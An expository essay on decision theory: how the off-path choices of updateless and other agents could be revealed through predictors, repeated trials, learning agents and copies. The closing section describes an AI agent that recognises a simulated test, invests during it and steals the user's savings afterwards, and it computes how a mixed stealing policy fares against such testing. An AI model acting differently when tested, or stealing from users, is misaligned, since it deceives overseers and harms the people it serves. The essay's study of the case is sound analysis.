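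One solution is to give the predictor a tiny chance of error. In the first post's version, the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up everybody if it is 1, and judges perfectly otherwise. If she draws 120, a traveller who never pays stays in the desert, but it makes sense to ask what that traveller would have done if the number had been 1. However, agents may have good reason to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one. In the transparent Newcomb problem, taking both boxes when B is empty adds ten cents to the best policy's expected value if the error rate is 1 in 10,000. If the predictor never errs, it adds nothing, and the two choices are equally good under the updateless rule.

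### An output for every input

The post's answer is to ask about inputs instead of situations. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who never pays will never reach the city, but we can still ask what her decision algorithm would return if given the input that she had arrived. Similarly, no legal chess game leads to a position with nine white pawns, but a chess program given such a position may still return a move.

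To make this exact, the post separates what an agent observes from what is true. One algorithm turns a sequence of observations into a label, such as "in the city", and a decision algorithm assigns an action to each label. For a traveller who never pays, no consistent world matches the label "in the city", but her decision algorithm still assigns "don't pay" to it. The driver forecasts that output, and is a perfect predictor if the forecast is always right. The post's author later realised that updateless decision theory already works much like this, because its policies include entries for observations that the agent could not make without contradiction.

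If the predictor works by simulation, the off-path choice does take place, inside the simulation. She runs the agent's program on a picture of a full box, and if the program takes both boxes, she leaves the real box empty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use a similar idea in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to explain why an updateless agent can refuse a blackmailer who plants a computer virus only when he expects payment. The agent acts as if it could not tell a real virus from one the blackmailer is merely imagining.

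A comment under *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes a bolder version, in which someone who receives a threat and refuses to pay is very likely just a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. An accurate simulation of Schwarz would presumably be just as sure, so his certainty doesn't show that he is real. But off-path choices make sense without the bolder claim, because a policy has an entry for "I have received a threat" whether or not the threat is real.

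This reading suits computer programs best, but even a program may crash or run forever on a strange input, in which case it has no output. The answer can also depend on what the input includes. An agent that sees only a full box may take both boxes. If the input also states that the predictor is perfect, an agent that knows its own code could deduce that part of the input is false, and might act on that instead. For people, it is hard to say what the inputs are.

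Economists have met a similar difficulty. Bacharach's framework for studying agreement between decision-makers requires each agent's decision rule to cover states of information that the agent could never be in, which critics considered a conceptual flaw. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) repairs this by adding counterfactual states to the model, so that for every body of information the rule covers, there is a state where the agent has exactly that information. The rule then makes sense in every case it covers, but the modeller added the counterfactual states for this purpose, and no observer will ever see an agent in one.

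### Dispositions

With people, it is more natural to think of an off-path choice as a disposition. A glass is fragile even if it never leaves a padded box, because its fragility depends on how it is made. Likewise, an agent that would take both boxes has some present feature, such as a character or a program, that would lead it to do so. Schwarz points out that Justin Fisher had already proposed a "disposition-based decision theory" that closely resembles FDT.

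A padded box only makes the glass unlikely to break, whereas a perfect predictor ensures that agents with a certain disposition never get to show it. A closer comparison is an infallible inspector who lets workers drop only the glasses that would survive. No fragile glass ever falls, but the inspector must be detecting some difference between the glasses she passes and the ones she rejects, which she couldn't do if a glass became fragile only by breaking.

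It is harder to say what would happen if one of the rejected glasses fell. If we hold the glass's fragility fixed, it would break, and the inspector would have let a fragile glass through. If we hold her perfect record fixed, the glass would have to be a tough one. Schwarz notes a similar ambiguity in Newcomb's problem. Suppose box B is empty. On the usual reading, an agent that took only box B would get nothing. If the predictor is very reliable, there is also a "backtracking" reading, on which the agent would get a million because the predictor would have foreseen its choice.

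Treating off-path choices as dispositions requires holding the agent fixed and letting the predictor be wrong. This makes sense if a "perfect" predictor is one who never in fact makes a mistake. If a mistake by her is logically impossible, talking about inputs is safer, because a program can have an output for the input "full box" even if no possible world contains both that agent and a full box.

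### Other players' beliefs

Game theorists face the problem because a strategy, their word for a policy, has to specify a move even at points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. *Lecture 15* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) gives an example. Player 1 can stop the game at once or pass to player 2, who can stop or pass back. If player 2 passes back, player 1 chooses between E and F. The numbers in this table are illustrative, but they match the players' preferences in the lecture.

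| How the game ends | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1 chooses E | 3 | 4 |
| Player 1 chooses F | 4 | 2 |

At the end of the game, player 1 would choose F, because 4 is more than 3. Player 2 expects this, so he would stop and get 3 rather than pass back and get 2. Player 1 would then get only 1 by passing, so she stops at once. Her strategy still has to include the choice of F, although she has no need to plan for the end of the game if she intends to stop at once.

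*Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein 1991) argues that a strategy describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan a good one. In the lecture, Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that the parts of a strategy for situations that a player's own moves rule out can represent what the other players believe she would do there. In the example, F represents player 2's belief about what player 1 would do. The belief matters even though nobody tests it, because if player 2 expected player 1 to choose E, he would pass back, and she would do better to pass in the first place.

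Osborne and Rubinstein point out some awkward consequences of treating a player's strategy as other players' beliefs about what she would do. It becomes odd to say that she chooses her strategy, since she doesn't choose what others believe. In games with three or more players, the usual solutions also assume that the others all have the same beliefs about what she would do. These beliefs can also seem unresponsive to evidence. In the chain-store game, a firm has branches in many cities and faces one possible competitor in each. In each city, it gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and the firm cooperates, and 0 if the competitor enters and the firm fights. In the standard solution, every competitor enters and the firm always cooperates. If strategies are beliefs, a competitor who has watched the firm fight repeatedly must still expect it to cooperate.

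In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) proposes a way to elicit players' plans and beliefs, and adopts Rubinstein's reading for points that a player's own strategy rules out. Beliefs about these points are hard to define. If player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop at once, he gives her passing a probability of zero, so he cannot use ordinary conditioning to work out what she would do next. Siniscalchi solves this by having players treat every such point as possible but arbitrarily unlikely, which resembles the driver's random number.

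The belief reading works badly for predictors. If an agent's choice on seeing a full box is just the predictor's belief about that choice, the predictor cannot be wrong about anyone whose box she leaves empty, and calling her accurate about them is meaningless. Siniscalchi's version doesn't apply to this case anyway, because the predictor moves first. No earlier move by the agent has ruled out a full box, and the agent's response to one is still part of its decision-making.

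### Three kinds of missing branch

The best reading depends on why the branch is missing. If Omega's coin lands heads, the tails branch is missing only because it didn't happen. Nesov made the coin deterministic, so it could not have landed tails given the past, but a world with a slightly different past where it lands tails is still consistent. In that world Omega asks for $100, and the agent's program or character determines the answer. This answer is not the same as Omega's belief about it, since Omega might be wrong.

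Sometimes the agent's own policy prevents the branch from occurring. If it does so through the agent's earlier moves, as when player 1 stops at once, the agent may never have considered what it would do later. The belief reading is most plausible here, because the other player's expectations affect the game even if the agent has no plan. If the policy prevents the branch through a predictor, the off-path choice has to be a fact about the agent, because the predictor is responding to it. This fact is a program's output when the input is a full box, or a person's disposition.

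Other branches are logically impossible. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses the 10,000th digit of pi, whether the digit is odd or even could not have been different. A program can still receive the wrong answer as an input and pay or refuse, so there is a fact about what it would do. But its output doesn't determine what else would be true if the digit were different. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* concedes that treating a false digit as an input avoids the contradiction but gives few hints about how to solve such problems in general.

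### Supposing that a function returns something else

FDT requires an agent to suppose something impossible even when everything it observes is true, because it has to consider its function returning outputs that the function does not in fact return. The fact that the function has an output for every input doesn't solve this problem, because here the agent has to suppose a false output rather than a false input.

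Schwarz objects that there is no good model of how to suppose something impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and conclude that there is no such number. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both transparent boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz adds that the agent's beliefs would violate the laws of probability, because it would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems should stay the same under the supposition. If they change, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

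Soares and Fallenstein had already described how explosion can mislead a program. Their program evaluates an agent's policies by looking for proofs that a given policy leads to a given outcome, starting with the best outcome. Suppose it examines an agent whose options are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and whose code simply returns Low. The program can prove that this agent does not choose Med. It can therefore prove that if the agent chooses Med, the outcome is 3, and it may recommend Med. The method is safe when the program examines itself. If the program could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and so would choose that policy. No such proof can therefore exist as long as arithmetic is consistent. This argument does not cover outside observers, who may be able to prove what an agent will do.

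Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition is possible because there could be agents who choose A, even if they don't follow FDT. It amounts to the dispositional reading from the agent's own point of view. An agent looking at transparent boxes could suppose that it is the kind that takes only box B when it is full, and infer that the predictor would probably have filled the box. Schwarz himself would still take both boxes, so he is offering a clearer way to state the theory without endorsing it.

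The change could affect what the theory recommends, because FDT's supposition covers everyone who follows FDT. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children. Under the narrower supposition that he himself is the kind of man who stays childless, his father's choice need not change. But this supposition may also remove the reason to cooperate with an identical copy, unless the agent supposes that the copy is of the same kind.

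Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the general worry by calling the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that an FDT agent needs no complete theory of impossible suppositions, because it only has to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if its own output were different. They add that people already reason about such suppositions fairly well. Their argument is most convincing when the predictor runs the agent's program, because her forecast is then whatever the program returns, and less convincing when she uses an imperfect model of the agent. Three years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious, writing that it was not clear that questions about the effects of an output the agent does not in fact give were even meaningful.

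One of Schwarz's commenters defends FDT by arguing that if the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent never sees a full box, so the extra $1,000 it would gain if it did see one is no argument for CDT. Schwarz answers that he meant a predictor who is very reliable but fallible. Some CDT agents would then find box B full and leave with $1,001,000, so the comparison no longer involves an impossible case.

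Observers can often leave this dispute open. To find out what an agent would do on seeing a full box, they only need to know what its program returns for that input. But to judge whether the agent's policy agrees with FDT, they need to work out what FDT recommends, which requires the harder supposition that the program returns something else.

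## Do repeated trials bring the hidden choices into view?

An observer who cannot read an agent's program could watch it for longer. If every decision point has some chance of coming up in each round, the agent will eventually reach all of them. The wait depends on the rarest decision point, which, with a good predictor, is usually the one the observer most wants to see.

### How many trials it takes

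Consider an agent that would take both transparent boxes if it saw box B full, and a predictor who errs 1 per cent of the time. She leaves box B empty in 99 rounds out of 100, so the agent meets a full box once in 100 rounds on average. An observer who watches exactly 100 rounds still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no full box at all. If the error rate is e, the number of rounds that gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one full box is

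n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

rounded up, which is roughly 3/e when e is small.

| Predictor's error rate | Average wait for a full box | Rounds for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 rounds | 29 |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 rounds | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 rounds | 29,956 |
| 0 | For ever | No number is enough |

The observer has to wait just as long with an agent that would take only box B when it is full. This agent nearly always finds box B full, so the observer rarely sees what it does when the box is empty. The wait is shorter in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has to choose whenever a fair coin lands tails, because five rounds give a 97 per cent chance of at least one tails. Repetition also lets an observer check Omega's forecasts by comparing what the agent does on tails with what Omega pays on heads.

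Many decision points make the wait much longer. The earlier agent, which receives one of two signals a day for ten days, could be in any of 1,024 situations on the tenth day. If the signals are fair coin tosses, an observer needs about 10,100 ten-day runs, or nearly 280 years, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing them all.

The figures for the boxes assume that the predictor's errors fall at random across rounds. But she may instead misjudge one agent in a hundred in every round, because that agent has a misleading face, and always judge the other 99 correctly. If those 99 would take both boxes, none of them would ever see a full one. Observers who watched 299 different agents for one round each would probably still see a full box, but they would learn only what an agent she misreads chooses.

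The predictor's acts become informative much sooner. If we start from even odds and the predictor's errors are independent, one empty box makes it 99 per cent probable that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full, and a second raises this to 99.99 per cent. This still requires trust in the predictor, and a run of empty boxes only partly supports that trust. Twenty empty boxes in a row would have about a one in a million chance of occurring if she filled boxes by tossing a coin, but would be certain if she never filled any.

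### When there is a next round

So far the agent has done the same thing whenever it met the same observation. But an agent with memory is never in quite the same situation twice. In *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Imperfect Feedback*, Battigalli and Bordoli (2022) call a plan for a single play of a game a strategy and a plan for the whole series a "superstrategy". An observer of repeated trials sees part of a superstrategy, which may include choices the agent would never make if it faced the problem only once.

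This can matter a lot in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor has only the agent's record, and forecasts that the agent will do whatever it did the last time the coin landed tails. An agent that pays $100 now will get $10,000 if the next toss lands heads, so paying raises the expected value of the next round by $5,000. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars today, it gains by paying whenever 5,000δ is more than 100, or δ is above 2 per cent. The forecast also stands until the next tails, so the agent collects $10,000 on every heads before then. With those later gains included, the expected gains are worth 10,000δ/(2 − δ) dollars today, which only lowers the threshold to 1.98 per cent.

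The discount can also represent doubt about whether there will be another round. An updateful agent therefore pays even if it thinks there is only a one-in-thirty chance of meeting the predictor again, simply because paying makes it richer. Updateless agents pay too, so payment no longer distinguishes the two.

Announcing a final round doesn't help an observer distinguish updateless from updateful agents with this predictor. No forecast depends on what the agent does in the last round, so even judged by the agent's initial beliefs, the best policy is to pay in every round but the last, and both kinds of agent follow it. The observer needs a predictor who responds to what the agent would do in the present round, whatever it did before. A CDT agent then refuses even in the middle of a long series, because paying has no effect on later forecasts.

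It is harder to say whether EDT agents will pay. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) finds that CDT has one natural extension to a series of choices and EDT has two. In one of EDT's extensions, the agent conditions only on its next action. Paying now may then be evidence that it will pay in later rounds and that the predictor will forecast this, which gives the agent a reason to pay. In the other, the agent conditions on its whole policy. It can then consider refusing now and paying from the next round onwards, which looks better than paying now.

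### Getting the one-shot problem back

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to have no later rounds. Each agent then chooses at most once, so an observer has to pool many agents and learns only what share of them would pay. Experiments that give each person a single task have the same limitation. The agent must also believe that there will be no more rounds, since by the calculation above, paying is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of another round is just over 2 per cent.

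An experimenter could instead keep the later rounds but remove the record of the agent's choices, so that nobody who might act on a choice learns of it. The predictor must then forecast in some other way, such as by reading the agent's program, but with human subjects she may have little evidence besides past choices. The observer's notes are also a record, and an agent that suspects a future predictor will see them has a reason to pay.

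Erasing the agent's memory between rounds makes each round the same decision point, so every answer bears on the same part of the policy. Erasure alone doesn't remove the incentive to pay, because an agent that has forgotten the earlier rounds still gains by paying if it knows that someone is keeping a record. It also prevents the agent from learning the rules by experience, so someone has to explain them every round. Nobody can reliably erase a person's memory in this way. A programmer can restart a program from the same saved state, but a deterministic program will only repeat its answer.

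### Punishments that nobody carries out

Some choices stay hidden even when there is no predictor and the trials never end. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional cooperator always cooperates, while a grim punisher cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Any two players of these types cooperate with each other in every round, so an observer cannot tell which type either player is. Battigalli and Bordoli call two strategies of a player's opponents "observationally equivalent" if, given what she does herself, she would receive the same messages from both.

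A player's response to an accidental defection would reveal his type. If the other player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, there is again a 95 per cent chance of at least one mistake in 299 rounds. Without such mistakes, one player has to defect on purpose, which may leave that player worse off.

Suppose each player gets 3 a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Permanent cooperation is then worth 30. Permanent defection is worth 50 against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against a grim punisher. If g is the probability that the partner is grim, defecting is worth 50 − 36g, which is less than 30 when g is above about 0.56. A player who is 60 per cent sure that her partner would punish her therefore never defects, and never finds out whether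 she was right. If he is an unconditional cooperator, she gets 20 less than she would have got by always defecting.

### Beliefs that nothing tests

Two unconditional cooperators who each take the other for a grim punisher are in a self-confirming equilibrium. Battigalli and Bordoli credit the term to a 1993 paper by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, and note that others had described the idea under different names. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs correctly predict everything she observes. Her beliefs can still be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never come up. Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the others' actual strategies. The two cooperators are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either would gain by defecting.

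The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker could get stuck in the same way if she has to learn from experience. If she believes that no traveller would pay, she leaves them all in the desert and gets no money, as she expected. She can discover that she wrongly trusted a traveller, because he doesn't pay, but not that she wrongly distrusted one, because she leaves him behind. Suppose half of all travellers would pay, and she recognises only one in ten of these and rescues nobody else. Everyone she rescues pays, so her record looks perfect, although she abandons nine out of ten people who would have paid. The earlier Bayesian calculations required her to be accurate about both sorts of traveller, which her record with the people she rescues can't show.

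More experience does not necessarily correct such beliefs. Battigalli and Bordoli study players who repeat a game forever and reason about one another's rationality. The two researchers assume that, after some date, each player assigns positive probability to what she will actually observe. The players then learn to predict their own observations exactly. If they care only about the current period, they eventually play a self-confirming equilibrium in each period, though not necessarily the same one. But they may never learn what would have happened if they had acted differently.

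The players do rule out some false beliefs by assuming that they will all choose only strategies that a rational player could choose. This assumption does not help the driver much, because updateless and updateful theories disagree about what a rational traveller would do in the city. She would have to settle that dispute before she could use the assumption.

### What a learning agent settles on

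If an agent learns during the trials, the trials change the policy that the observer is trying to discover. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this for value-based reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). A value-based learner estimates the reward for each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In the environments they consider, rewards can depend on the learner's policy (its probability of choosing each action) as well as on the action it takes.

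In their version of Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, let p be the probability that the learner takes one box. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5, which is 5 more whatever p is. But the learner's average reward over all rounds is 5 + 5p, which is highest if it always takes one box. A learner that keeps trying both actions discovers the difference of 5, so if it settles on a policy, it settles on taking both boxes. It then earns 5 a round, when always taking one box would have earned 10.

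Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the final policy must be "strongly ratifiable", which means that every action the agent takes is the best one available given that it has that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only policy that qualifies.

The result changes if the learner stops exploring. It may have learned that taking both boxes earns 5 during a period when it regularly did so, and later that taking one box earns 10 once that became its habit. Taking both now would earn 15, but the learner never discovers this because it no longer experiments. Its false belief that taking both would still earn only 5 can keep it taking one box indefinitely, which earns more than regularly taking both.

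The theorem also applies only to states that the learner visits infinitely often, which matters when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills box B with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking a full box alone. A learner that takes both boxes except when exploring then sees a full box only as often as it would explore. If it explores in round t with probability 1/t, an observer can expect about 14 full boxes in the first million rounds. If the probability is 1/t², the observer can expect fewer than two, however long the trials last. In that case, the theorem does not constrain what the learner does with a full box.

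Some learners may never settle. Bell and colleagues tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss costs 10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. In five runs, the learner kept switching between moves, in cycles that grew longer. The researchers believe the learner's long-run move frequencies never converge, though they have not proved it. An observer who stopped at any point would get a misleading average.

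In repeated counterfactual mugging, a value-based learner that keeps exploring will learn to refuse to pay if Omega responds directly to its policy. Each time the coin lands tails, paying leaves it $100 worse off than refusing and has no effect on later rounds. Its refusal results from this way of learning, so an observer cannot infer from it what the agent would have done on first meeting Omega.

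### Events of probability zero

Another kind of learner, based on Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism, ends up paying. The theory is designed for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that such an agent allows for any forecast a predictor might make, but treats any outcome where its own action proves the forecast wrong as infinitely good. Those outcomes can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the forecasts were correct.

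The agent also keeps account of branches that did not occur. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's expected value to a constant that it carries forward, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In counterfactual mugging, an agent deciding whether to pay after tails carries forward 0.5 × $10,000 from heads and subtracts 0.5 × $100, which gives the same $4,950 as before the toss. Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, and it chooses the optimal action in Newcomb's problem. Their agent handles only stateless problems, so it does not yet cover cases where the agent sees something before it chooses.

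*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to repeated counterfactual mugging. The agent begins each round knowing nothing about the forecast, and paying is the optimal policy. Given the same predictor and coin tosses, an infra-Bayesian learner and a value-based learner could therefore settle on opposite choices.

Kosoy says that an infra-Bayesian agent will converge to the updateless payoff in any finite problem of this kind if two conditions hold. The right hypothesis must be among those it considers, and the problem must be "pseudocausal". Roughly, a problem is pseudocausal if what happens never depends on what the agent would do in an event of probability zero. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post from the series that introduced the theory, gives the formal condition. Let Θ(π) be the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis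 allows for an agent with policy π. Leaving out the constant for lost branches, the condition is:

If m is in Θ(π), and π′ could also produce every history that m allows, then m is in Θ(π′)

Transparent boxes with a perfect predictor violate this condition. Let π be the policy of taking both boxes whatever the agent sees, and let π′ be the updateless policy of taking only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Under π, the only possible history is that box B is empty and the agent takes both. An agent with policy π′ would also take both boxes if B were empty, so the condition requires this history to be possible under π′ too. But a perfect predictor always fills box B under π′, because she responds to what the agent would do if the box were full, which the history under π does not reveal.

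This is a problem for the agent as well as for the observer. In the agent's worst case, the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes and leaves B empty, and the agent never gets the chance to prove her wrong. The post describes the agent as "locked out". Both policies then have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the updateless one.

Perfect predictors cause this trouble only when a false forecast keeps the agent out of the situation where she could prove it wrong. A driver who wrongly expects a traveller not to pay leaves her in the desert, where she can't show that she would have paid. A blackmailer who wrongly expects payment sends a threat, which gives the victim a chance to prove him wrong by refusing. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gets to act on half of all coin tosses.

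For the transparent boxes, any chance of error by the predictor is enough for an agent to reason its way to the updateless policy, because an infinite reward outweighs any probability above zero. But if the predictor makes one error in a million rounds, an observer would need about three million rounds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the hidden choice. The post adds that if the imaginary reward were finite, the method would fail for very improbable situations.

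With a perfect predictor, the theory needs one of two other repairs, both of which Kosoy considers "a little hacky". The first gives impossible events infinitesimal probabilities. Everitt and colleagues make the related assumption that an agent's model of itself gives every action some positive probability, because an agent cannot condition on an action it is certain not to take. The second repair makes the agent slightly erratic by having a biased coin occasionally reverse its intended action. The predictor forecasts the intention but fills the box according to the resulting action.

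Adding noise in this way could badly mislead an observer. An agent that intends to take both boxes would find box B full only in rounds where the coin reverses its choice. So whenever the observer saw box B full, the agent would take only that box, the opposite of what it intended.

An agent's choice in a situation that has probability zero can still affect what an observer sees. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent after every action. The simulated agent receives the same history, except that all past rewards are zero. If it chooses the same action as the real agent, the real agent gets a reward of 1, and otherwise it gets −1. Every real reward after the first action is therefore 1 or −1, so from then on the all-zero history never actually occurs. An observer can still learn from the rewards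 whether the agent would have acted differently in that history, because the environment runs the agent's program on it.

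## Can a copy stand in for the branch that did not happen?

A deterministic program that restarts from the same saved state can still show another part of its policy if it receives a different input. In the transparent boxes problem, an observer can give one copy of an agent a full box B and another copy an empty one. These two runs are enough to tell which of the four policies the agent has, so the observer doesn't have to wait for the predictor to make a mistake.

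For the agent that receives one of two signals a day for ten days, an observer who chooses the signals needs only 1,024 runs, one for each possible sequence, instead of about 10,100.

Copies can also reveal punishments that never happen in the real game. If a player's partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a program, and she suspects that it is a grim punisher, she can save its state, defect against a copy, and continue the real game with the original. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies players who can learn one another's moves by running their code, but each simulation lowers the payoff of the player who runs it. If the player is 60 per cent sure that her partner is grim, a simulation is worth up to 8 to her, because there is a 40 per cent chance that it will show that her partner cooperates unconditionally, in which case she could get 20 more by defecting.

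Nobody can do the same with a person, who remembers having answered before, so experimenters who study people usually have to compare different groups. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that it is clear what an AI agent will remember, whereas human memory is hard to predict.

In counterfactual mugging, only a copy that sees tails has a choice to make. A copy that sees heads is still useful, because Omega's response to it reveals what Omega predicted the agent would do on tails. An observer with one copy of each kind can compare that prediction with the actual choice, and can detect when Omega pays an agent that would have refused.

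### Two copies that have to disagree

Dai used a thought experiment with two copies to expose a flaw in the first version of updateless decision theory. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Under the first version of the theory, copy 1 takes its number as given and asks what each answer would imply about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both answers look worthless. If choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both answers then look worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and choose A too, leaving both with nothing.

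Dai's second version solves the problem by having the agent compare whole policies before it takes its number into account. Answering A to both numbers or B to both earns nothing, while either policy that answers A to one number and B to the other earns $10 for each copy. The agent has to choose between those two policies arbitrarily, but both copies run the same program, so they make the same choice. This would not be guaranteed if the copies were replaced by two programs with different code.

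An observer who sees copy 1 answer A cannot tell whether the policy is coordinated, because the agent may respond to the number 2 with B, which wins, or with A, which loses. Copy 2's answer shows the whole policy but not the decision procedure behind it. An agent using Dai's first version could give the same two answers if it happened to assume that copy 2 would choose B whatever copy 1 did.

Without the numbers, two deterministic copies would receive the same input and give the same answer, so no policy could win. For the same reason, an observer who wants to learn about a branch that did not happen needs copies that differ only in their input.

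### Varying a prize that no copy receives

An agent that pays Omega after tails may do so because of the $10,000 it could have received on heads, or it may give $100 to anyone who asks. To find out which, an experimenter can run several fresh copies, tell each that the coin landed tails, and ask each for $100 while varying the prize Omega would have given on heads.

If the prize is X and Omega is a perfect predictor, paying has an expected value of 0.5X − $50 before the toss, and refusing has an expected value of $0. An updateless agent that maximises expected money therefore pays when the prize is above $100, while an updateful one refuses whatever the prize. The table compares both with an agent that always pays.

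| Prize on heads | Value of paying, before the toss | Updateless maximiser | Updateful maximiser | Fixed rule of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$50 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| $50 | −$25 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| $150 | $25 | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| $10,000 | $4,950 | Pays | Refuses | Pays |

We need two copies to tell the three agents apart, because the updateless agent behaves like the fixed-rule agent when the prize is $10,000 and like the updateful agent when it is $50. If one copy's prize is above $100 and the other's is below, each agent gives a different pair of answers. Every copy sees tails and none can receive the prize, so if an agent's answer changes with the prize, its choice must depend in some way on a branch that it believes did not occur.

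An agent could produce the updateless pattern with a cruder rule, such as paying whenever the prize is larger than the request. The experimenter can detect this rule by also varying the coin's odds. With a prize of $150 and a 25 per cent chance of heads, paying is worth 0.25 × $150 − 0.75 × $100 = −$37.50, so the updateless agent refuses, while an agent with the cruder rule still pays.

The prize at which an agent starts to pay is harder to interpret. If the agent thinks Omega forecasts correctly with probability r, it should start paying when the prize exceeds $100 / (2r − 1). That is about $102 if r is 0.99, and $200 if r is 0.75. But an agent that fully trusts Omega and cares half as much about money in the lost branch would also switch at $200. So the experimenter can't tell from the switching point alone whether an agent doubts Omega or cares less about the lost branch.

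Refusing whatever the prize also doesn't prove that an agent is updateful. An updateless agent does the same if it thinks that No-mega, who rewards refusers, is at least half as likely as Omega and always matches Omega's prize.

### Copies that are not quite the same

If the program is deterministic, and the copy shares the agent's state and receives exactly the same input the agent would have received, the copy gives the answer the agent would have given. These conditions are stricter than they sound, because the state includes everything in memory and the input includes anything else the program can read. A copy that checks the clock may read a different time than the agent would have. A copy that sees a light showing that the other copy has already chosen has information the other lacked, and may choose differently because of it.

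A similar agent, such as a slightly older version of the program, is weaker evidence. If it would make the same choice as the agent with probability s, its choice is as informative as the forecast of a predictor with accuracy s. But s is hard to estimate. An observer can measure how often two versions agree at decision points both have reached, but they may differ at the one the agent never reached. For example, two versions might always leave the $1,000 behind when box B is full and still act differently when it is empty.

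Many programs, including most language models in ordinary use, also choose partly at random. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as a probability distribution over the available actions at each decision point. By restarting such an agent many times, the observer can estimate how often it pays. If 73 out of 100 copies pay, the probability of paying is probably between 64 and 82 per cent, and more copies would narrow the range. But they would not show what this particular agent would have done had the coin landed tails. If the program takes its random numbers from a stored seed, the observer can restore the seed along with everything else, and the copy will then choose as the original would have.

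Copies can also coordinate in ways that don't show up in how often they make each choice. Suppose copies of an agent in Dai's game choose A half the time when their number is 1, and half the time when it is 2. The copies may be guessing each time, so that a pair wins half its games, or they may use a shared seed to pick one of the two winning policies, so that a pair wins every game. Observers who run single copies with fresh seeds will see the same frequencies in both cases, however many copies they run. They can tell the cases apart only by running copies in pairs with a shared seed.

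### Staged branches

When an experimenter tells a copy that the coin has landed tails, there may have been no toss. The copy's answer is informative only if the copy would respond in the same way to a real toss. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) treats this as achievable for AI agents. It assumes that running a copy simulates an agent faithfully and that the agent cannot tell a sufficiently good simulation from reality, though it adds that the second assumption can be problematic. Tewolde and colleagues recall that this assumption failed in the emissions scandal of 2015, when some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected when the car was being tested.

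*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example in which an AI agent manages a user's savings. Investing them is worth 1 to the agent and stealing them is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in simulation, and if it steals there, it never gets control of the money and receives 0. An agent that can recognise the simulation invests in it and steals afterwards, for a payoff of 3. The user then learns nothing from the simulation about what the agent does with real savings.

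If the agent can't tell the difference, it has to steal with the same probability p in the simulation and in reality. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p) = 1 + p − 2p²

This is highest when p is 1/4. An observer who ran many copies would see about a quarter of them steal, and could correctly expect the agent to steal at the same rate when in charge of real money. But if the user never ran tests and the agent knew this, it would steal every time. The test shows the agent's policy accurately only because that policy takes the test into account.

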